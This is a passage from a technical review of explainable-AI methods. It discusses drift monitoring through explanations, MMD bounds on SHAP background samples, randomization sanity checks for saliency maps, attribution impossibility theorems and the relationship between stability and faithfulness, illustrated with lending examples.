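Szandala and Raczkowski (2026), in *Does the Explanation Drift Before the Guarantee?*, tested whether explanations can give an early warning. They trained models to recognize artificial graphs that contained either of two patterns, then gradually removed one pattern from the new data. A model that can use both patterns should keep predicting correctly from the remaining one, while its explanations change immediately.

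The model counted as having failed when sets of possible labels, guaranteed to contain the correct label at least 90% of the time, no longer did so. The monitor tracked how much importance the explanations gave to the original patterns and how that importance was distributed among types of connection. In a stream of 130 steps, it raised an alarm a median of 8 to 14.5 steps before failure for four kinds of gradual change. It gave no early warning when both patterns disappeared suddenly.

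How early the warning came also depended on whether the model had learned a backup pattern. Of 30 models trained on the same kind of data, 18 could still classify the graphs accurately without the first pattern. As the nodes carrying that pattern gradually disappeared, the importance signal gave a median of 29 steps' warning for these models. For the other 12, the warning typically came too late.

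The importance signal also missed failures with a different cause. When the researchers added background connections but left both patterns unchanged, the guarantee failed in all 30 runs, and the signal flagged none of them. The signal based on the distribution of importance detected this change. It uses total variation distance (half the sum of the absolute differences between two sets of shares) rather than MMD.

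Szandala and Raczkowski used MMD as a competing detector, but applied it to the number of connections per node rather than to explanations. When each detector's threshold was set to avoid false alarms on harmless changes, MMD gave a median of 8 steps' warning, compared with 3 for the importance signal. MMD also detected the added background connections, but at the default threshold it raised false alarms in 87% of harmless runs. A lender wanting the earliest warning might prefer to monitor the inputs and use the explanations to judge whether a change affects the model.

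Zafar, El-Sharif and Khan (2026), in *FMMO*, report cases in which they added noise to the data and false positive rates rose sharply for protected groups, while the SHAP feature attributions looked stable. They compared the overlap and order of the features with the highest average absolute SHAP values, not the full distributions. Neither measure detects a change in the scale of the scores. Their result is a good reason not to monitor only a list of top features, but it doesn't show that a distribution test would have missed the change.

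### How far can a new reference sample move an explanation?

MMD can also help choose the background rows that SHAP uses to fill in missing features. *Efficient and Accurate Explanation Estimation with Distribution Compression* (Baniecki, Casalicchio and colleagues, 2024) relates the change in an explanation to the MMD between the old and new background samples, which are samples of data rather than of explanations.

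Let v(S) be the model's average output when the features in S keep the applicant's values and the background sample supplies the rest. If P and Q are two background samples, the bound is

|v_P(S) − v_Q(S)| ≤ C · MMD(P, Q)

where C is the largest absolute output of the model. A Shapley value is an average of differences between two such terms, so it can change by at most twice this amount. Baniecki and colleagues prove a similar bound for global explanations, which average the explanations of many inputs. C is then the largest possible length of an individual explanation.

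The proof writes the change in v as an integral of the model's output multiplied by the difference between two densities. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality then separates the output from the densities:

|∫ f(z)(p(z) − q(z)) dz| ≤ √(∫ f(z)² dz) · √(∫ (p(z) − q(z))² dz)

Here z stands for the missing features, and p and q are smoothed versions of the two samples. The last factor is the distance between the smoothed densities, which is a special case of MMD. The paper replaces the other factor with C, but this is valid only if the integral covers a region of volume at most 1, for example when every feature runs from 0 to 1. For a region of volume V, the constant should be C√V.

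The bound holds for the smoothed samples, but SHAP uses the actual rows, for which the bound can be badly wrong. Suppose a model outputs 1 if x is above 0.5 and 0 otherwise. If the background sample is a single row, replacing a row at 0.499 with one at 0.501 changes the average output from 0 to 1. Yet the ordinary MMD between these two one-row samples, with a Gaussian kernel and σ = 0.4, is only 0.005. Models built from decision trees have many such jumps.

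MMD is the largest difference in averages that any function with norm at most 1 can produce, so for the actual rows, the change in v is at most the MMD times the norm of the model's output, viewed as a function of the missing features. Smooth functions can have a small norm, but a function with a jump has no finite norm under a Gaussian kernel, so this bound doesn't help with trees, whose outputs jump.

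Baniecki and colleagues present their bound mainly as a reason to choose background rows with a low MMD from the full dataset. Their method, compress then explain, does this with an algorithm called kernel thinning, which selects about √n rows from a dataset of n. They compared the resulting explanations with explanations based on all the rows, and repeated each experiment 33 times.

On five standard tabular datasets, the average error was about 20% to 45% lower with the chosen rows than with the same number of random rows. For Kernel SHAP on the Give Me Some Credit dataset, the error fell by 39% and its standard deviation between repeats halved. Hwang and colleagues found that SHAP's top feature on this same dataset often changed with a new random background.

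Across more than 50 datasets, compress then explain often matched the accuracy of random sampling while using a third to half as many rows. Choosing 128 rows from 20,000 took less than a second, while calculating Kernel SHAP for 9,000 inputs with 128 background rows took half an hour. In neural networks that classified images, compress then explain also reduced the error of a gradient-based method by 35% on handwritten digits and 21% on CIFAR-10.

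Using cluster centres as the background often gave larger errors, which fits Hwang and colleagues' finding that K-means centres can give stable but different explanations. On the five tabular datasets, kernel thinning also brought the sample closer to the full data on three other distance measures, including Wasserstein distance, while clustering gave no consistent improvement.

These experiments measure how closely explanations computed with a small background match those computed with a large one. They don't show which large background is appropriate, such as all past applicants or only the approved ones.

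## Does a stable explanation deserve more trust?

A lender could make its explanations perfectly stable by giving the same scores for every refusal, such as 0.5 for income, 0.3 for debt ratio and 0.2 for loan purpose. These scores don't depend on the model, so they would stay the same even if the lender replaced it with random decisions.

*Reliable Explanations or Random Noise?* (2026) rules out constant explanations by also requiring the attribution to change when the model's output changes a lot. The paper proves that no explanation method can meet this requirement and remain stable under small perturbations at a point where the output jumps. Suppose a model outputs 1 for incomes of at least $50,000 and 0 for anything lower. Applicants earning $49,999 and $50,000 get opposite outputs, so their attributions would have to be clearly different to meet the requirement and nearly equal to be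 stable.

A robustness check therefore needs a stated expectation about which changes should move the explanation.

| | Explanation stays the same | Explanation changes |
|---|---|---|
| Model's behaviour stays the same | Expected, but a constant explanation would do this too | The method adds noise, or the tester overlooked a change in behaviour |
| Model's behaviour changes | The explanation misses the change | Expected, but random scores would do this too |

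A constant explanation does well in the top row and badly in the bottom row, and random scores do the reverse. Testing only one row will therefore always fail to rule out one of these useless explanations.

The top-right cell is the hardest to interpret, because "behaviour" can mean the output at one input or the outputs all around it. If robustness is judged by output similarity, the earlier max(x₁, x₂) example falls in the top row, even though its saliency should have changed.

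### Randomizing the weights and the labels

The bottom row needs a change that is certain to alter the model. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) destroyed what Inception v3, a trained photograph classifier, had learned by replacing its weights with random numbers. They started at the output and worked down to the input in 17 stages, explaining the same photograph at each stage and comparing the resulting saliency map with the original. They also randomized one layer at a time, and repeated the tests on small networks that classify images of handwritten digits and clothing.

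They compared maps using Spearman's rank correlation between pixel scores, calculated once with the signs and once without. They also used the structural similarity index (SSIM), which compares the means, variances and covariance of small patches, and correlated the patterns of edges in the two maps.

Gradient saliency changed substantially, but guided backpropagation barely changed, even when every weight was random. Guided backpropagation calculates a gradient but sets negative values to zero each time the gradient passes back through a ReLU unit. Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies the guided backpropagation map by the Grad-CAM map, also barely changed. Adebayo and colleagues judged that ordinary Grad-CAM passed, though on Inception v3 its SSIM stayed about as high as that of the two methods that failed.

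The conclusion about integrated gradients depended on the signs of the pixel scores. An image with four pixels, (1, 1, 0, 0), shows why. If the baseline is all zeros and the model is linear, each pixel's score is its weight times its value.

| | Weights | Integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|
| Trained | (2, −1, 3, 1) | (2, −1, 0, 0) |
| Randomized | (−1, 2, 1, −2) | (−1, 2, 0, 0) |

With the signs kept, the rank correlation between the two explanations is −1, and it would average zero over many random draws. Without the signs, it is 0.78 and can never be lower, because the two blank pixels always score zero. The input's shape therefore remains visible in the explanation whatever the weights are. On Inception v3, the bird in one photograph was still recognizable in the integrated gradients map after several stages of randomization, although the signed correlation dropped to zero almost at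 once.

For the second test, Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the training labels and trained networks on the digits and clothing until they had memorized over 95% of the wrong labels. These networks did no better than chance on new images. Gradient saliency and Grad-CAM gave clearly different maps for these networks than for networks trained on the correct labels. Guided backpropagation still gave positive scores to most of the digit, so a viewer could easily have mistaken its map for a sensible explanation.

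An edge detector, a standard image filter that marks sharp changes in brightness without using a model, produced output that looked strikingly similar to some of the saliency maps. Adebayo and colleagues attribute the resemblance to convolution. They illustrate this with a network that adds up the ReLU outputs of a single 3 × 3 filter. In this network, the gradient at a pixel depends only on which nearby ReLU units are active. In a uniform patch of sky, neighbouring pixels have the same pattern of active units and so the same gradient. At an edge the pattern changes, so the edge appears in the map even if the filter is random.

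### Objections to the randomization tests

A saliency map can also stay the same because the correct explanation has not changed. If a digit is on a blank background, a trained network can use only the digit, and a random network may respond mostly to the digit too. Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, argue that the task is a confounder because it determines both what the trained model learns and which images the tester explains.

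They designed tasks in which a trained network and a random one should differ. In one, they placed two small photographs side by side, such as an espresso and a baboon, and the label depended only on the object from the first of two groups. Guided backpropagation highlighted both photographs for a random network, but only the espresso for a network trained on the task. It did equally well on digits with an added shape, where one network had to name the digit and another the shape.

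These results show that guided backpropagation depends at least partly on the model. The evidence is example maps judged by eye, a practice Adebayo and colleagues warned against, though it is easier to defend when the correct region is known. Someone debugging a classifier of ordinary, centred photographs still couldn't use guided backpropagation to tell a trained network from a random one. Yona and Greenfeld accept that an explanation should depend on the model, but conclude that the test may be too easy to pass to help anyone choose between methods.

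Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, object to ranking methods by how much their maps change. One factor in SSIM is

(2σ_AB + C) / (σ_A² + σ_B² + C)

where σ_A² and σ_B² are the variances of two patches, σ_AB is their covariance and C is a small constant. For unrelated maps the covariance is zero and the factor is close to zero, which counts as the best possible result. A method that drew a fresh random heatmap every time would therefore come top. Gradients in deep ReLU networks resemble noise, so some of gradient saliency's good showing may come from its noisiness.

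The order of randomization also matters. The network computes f(x) = g(φ(x)), where φ is the lower layers and g the upper ones. Randomizing from the top changes g first. If φ doesn't depend on a patch of lake, the output can't depend on it whatever g is, so the patch's score in a faithful explanation must still be near zero.

Strong signals from φ also tend to stay strong. Binder and colleagues compare two groups of units feeding into the same neuron, one with activations at least K times as large as the other's. If the groups are the same size, K is 10 and the strong group's random weights give it a positive total, the weak group contributes more than the strong group at most about 3% of the time. In ResNet-34, which has connections that skip over layers, randomizing one late layer left the scores for the 1,000 classes strongly correlated with the originals. The explanation hardly changed,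 which was appropriate because the scores stayed so similar.

Binder and colleagues then tested faithfulness directly on 1,000 ImageNet photographs by blurring the highest-scored regions and measuring how far the prediction fell. Guided backpropagation and several versions of layer-wise relevance propagation clearly beat gradient saliency and integrated gradients, reversing the order from the randomization test. Most of the team helped invent relevance propagation. They acknowledge that their measure is imperfect because blurred photographs are also unnatural.

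Their argument about the layers explains why a map might change little while the lower layers keep their trained weights, but guided backpropagation maps barely changed even after Adebayo and colleagues randomized all the weights. Yona and Greenfeld's explanation, that a random network also responds to the object, fits that result better.

In response to these objections, Binder and colleagues would use the test only as a pass-or-fail check. They also suggest measuring change only in features the model responds to, or leaving out whatever passes through skip connections. They concede that these refinements have to be tailored to each architecture, so the test would no longer be general. They think randomizing from the bottom up could be more informative, because it removes the strongly activated features.

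A method's result on one model also may not hold for another. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors*, Padmanabhan, Plöger and colleagues (2023) randomized the weights of three networks that locate objects in photographs and scored how visibly the saliency maps changed. A higher score means the map is more sensitive to the weights. Guided backpropagation scored 7 on EfficientDet-D0 and 1 on Faster R-CNN. EfficientDet-D0 has no ReLU units, so guided backpropagation has nothing to set to zero and reduces to the ordinary gradient. The scores come from inspecting only 15 detections, but the ReLU example supports the paper's recommendation to test each combination of model and method separately.

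### One attribution, two opposite behaviours

An explanation can pass the tests in both rows of the table and still not answer the user's question. In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) consider a user who sees a feature's attribution at x and wants to know how the model behaves near x, for instance whether raising the feature slightly would raise or lower the output.

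The theorem covers attribution methods that are complete and linear, including SHAP and integrated gradients. A method is complete if its scores add up to the output at x minus the average output over the baseline. It is linear if, when a model is a sum of separate functions, one for each feature, each feature's score depends only on its own function.

Take two lenders whose models use only income, in tens of thousands of dollars. The applicant is at 3 and the baseline is 0.

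| Model | Score at 0 | Score at 3 | Attribution to income | Effect of a small raise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight: x | 0 | 3 | 3 | Score rises |
| Bent: 2x up to 2, then 6 − x | 0 | 3 | 3 | Score falls |

With one feature, completeness alone fixes the attribution at f(3) − f(0), which is 3 for both models. Any rule that guesses the direction from the attribution therefore has the same probability p of outputting "rises" for both. It is correct for the straight model with probability p and for the bent model with probability 1 − p, so its two success rates add up to 1, as they would for a coin flip.

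The theorem extends this to any number of features and any pair of local behaviours. It needs two conditions:

- The baseline must put some weight outside the neighbourhood the user is asking about. Here 0 is well away from 3.
- The set of possible models must be rich enough to behave one way near x and bend elsewhere. ReLU networks of reasonable size can do this, but linear models can't.

Under these conditions, for every attribution value and every local behaviour, there is a model that has both. This is a worst-case result over all such models, so it doesn't mean that every SHAP value is uninformative.

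Checking for stability would not reveal the problem here. Moving the applicant from 3.0 to 3.1 changes the attribution by only 0.1 in either model. If the second lender retrained 20 times and got the bent model each time, the attribution would be 3 in every run, and an applicant who took that positive score as advice to earn more would be wrong every time.

In both examples, the gradient is less stable but more reliable for predicting the effect of a small change. It is 1 for the straight model and −1 for the bent one, so it gives the right direction for a small enough change. In the max example, the steadier Shapley values rate both features about equally, although only one of them affects the output when the change is very small.

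Worst cases might be rare in practice, so Bilodeau and colleagues also tested real networks. They trained ten networks on each of five tabular and three image datasets, and varied single features by up to 10% of their range. They tested whether attributions could be used to identify the better direction to move a feature and to tell if the feature affected the output at all. SHAP and integrated gradients were close to random guessing in almost every experiment. Gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME did much better on some of the tabular data, but no method did well on images.

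They propose running the model on changed inputs. For the two lenders, one extra evaluation at 3.1 is enough. With more features, the number of evaluations needed rises quickly. They estimate that checking whether a 5% change in ten pixels could move the output by more than 1% takes about 20,000 evaluations for 90% sensitivity, and only if the output is known not to change too steeply.

### Do stable methods tend to be faithful?

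Few studies measure stability and faithfulness on the same explanations. *DocXEval* (Saifullah, Dembinsky and colleagues, 2026) does so for 13 explanation methods, using four language and document models on eight datasets of receipts, forms and other documents. To measure robustness, it adds small random noise to the inputs and records the largest and average changes in the explanation. For faithfulness, it uses about ten measures, most of which remove words or image patches and compare the effect on the output with the explanation's scores for those words or patches.

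Attention rollout, which combines a model's attention weights across its layers, was the most robust method, followed by raw attention, integrated gradients and occlusion. The four most faithful methods were occlusion, raw attention, feature ablation (which removes one word or patch at a time) and integrated gradients. Three methods appear on both lists. If the lists were unrelated, an overlap that large would happen only about 5% of the time, so there is some evidence that robustness and faithfulness go together across methods.

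Attention rollout, the most robust method, is the exception. Its faithfulness results varied, so choosing a method by stability alone would have led to a poor choice. SmoothGrad shows a sharper conflict, with high robustness but low faithfulness. *φ-Table* (2025) cites earlier work in which smoothing or robust training made explanations less sensitive without necessarily keeping them faithful.

Saifullah and colleagues correlated the faithfulness measures with one another but not with the robustness measures. Their rankings also compare different methods, whereas an auditor usually has many explanations from one method. It remains an open question whether the more stable explanations from a given method are also the more faithful ones.

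The choice of faithfulness measure could change the answer. Infidelity, as Shanklin and colleagues calculated it, gave nearly identical scores to almost all the methods, so a study that relied on it would probably have found no relationship between faithfulness and anything else. Faithfulness correlation was more informative. It removes random groups of features and correlates the drop in output with each group's total score. They note that this correlation is defined only if both quantities vary. An explanation that gave every feature the same score would be perfectly stable, but all groups of equal size would have the same total, so its faithfulness correlation would be undefined.

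### Rejecting the explanation or questioning the model

The case for rejecting an unstable explanation is clearest when the explanation changes but the model and input do not. *Knowing What You Cannot Explain* (2025) measures stability in this case as the average correlation between explanations from ten runs of the same method. Any disagreement among the ten is error, so a lender that sends out one of them is giving partly random reasons.

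Stability under retraining also matters when the reader wants to learn about something other than the model, as a refused loan applicant does. If the main reason for the refusal depends on the random seed used in training, the applicant learns little from it about their finances, even if it is faithful to the deployed model. Instability also gives the lender a choice it shouldn't have, because it could train many equally accurate models and deploy whichever produced the least embarrassing reasons. An auditor who checked the notices against that model would find them accurate.

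However, models that really differ should get different explanations, which is the point behind the collinearity theorem. Recourse can require sudden changes even within one model. Bilodeau and colleagues describe a proof by Fokkema, de Heide and van Erven that attributions which change continuously with the input can fail to give recourse near points where the best direction switches. Suppose a lender approves loans below $10,000 and above $30,000 but refuses those in between. The nearest approved amount is lower for someone asking for $19,900 but higher for someone asking for $20,100. An attribution whose sign gives the direction can't change continuously between these two cases without passing through zero, where it indicates no direction.

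Smoothing away that kind of instability would also mislead an engineer looking for the model's faults, by making the model look more stable than it is.

Running the models can often show whether their explanations differ because the models do or because of the explanation method. *Metamorphic Testing with the Rashomon Set* (2026) proposes that when two equally accurate models have different explanations, their outputs should also change by different amounts when the features change. Suppose one of the lender's models is explained by income and the other by the debt ratio. The lender can raise income by the same amount in both. If the first model's score moves much more, the explanations differ because the models do. If both scores move equally, and the same happens with the debt ratio, the explanation method is the likelier cause.

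The paper applies a similar check to explanations that agree. If two models have the same top feature, changing that feature should move both predictions in the same direction. The straight and bent models fail this check. Both give income an attribution of 3, but raising income to 3.1 moves one model's score up and the other's down.
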